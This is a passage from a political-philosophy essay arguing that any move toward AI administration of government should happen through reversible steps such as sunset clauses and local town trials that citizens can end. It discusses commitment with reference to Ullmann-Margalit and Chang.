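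Manor would also limit the experiments a liberal order permits. They could be quite radical, such as choosing representatives by lot, so long as they don't violate basic rights, but a liberal order should worry about any that could end in catastrophe. A town charter could probably stay within these limits if residents kept their national votes and could end the experiment. A town that gave up the power to end it would raise the same problem as the national charter on a smaller scale, because it too would bind an outvoted minority and the town's children.

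A country that used sunset clauses and local trials might end up with a great deal of AI administration, and its citizens might come to value it deeply. They would have got there through a series of reversible choices, which is how Ullmann-Margalit advised people to avoid opting. They might even have committed to it along the way, since a commitment in Chang's sense need not be permanent.

Some supporters would object that a country that keeps the option of going back may never fully commit to its new way of life. Similarly, a couple who married for renewable five-year terms would have something worthwhile, but perhaps not what most people want from a marriage. This objection has some force, but a marriage binds only two people, both of whom agreed to it, and they can still divorce.
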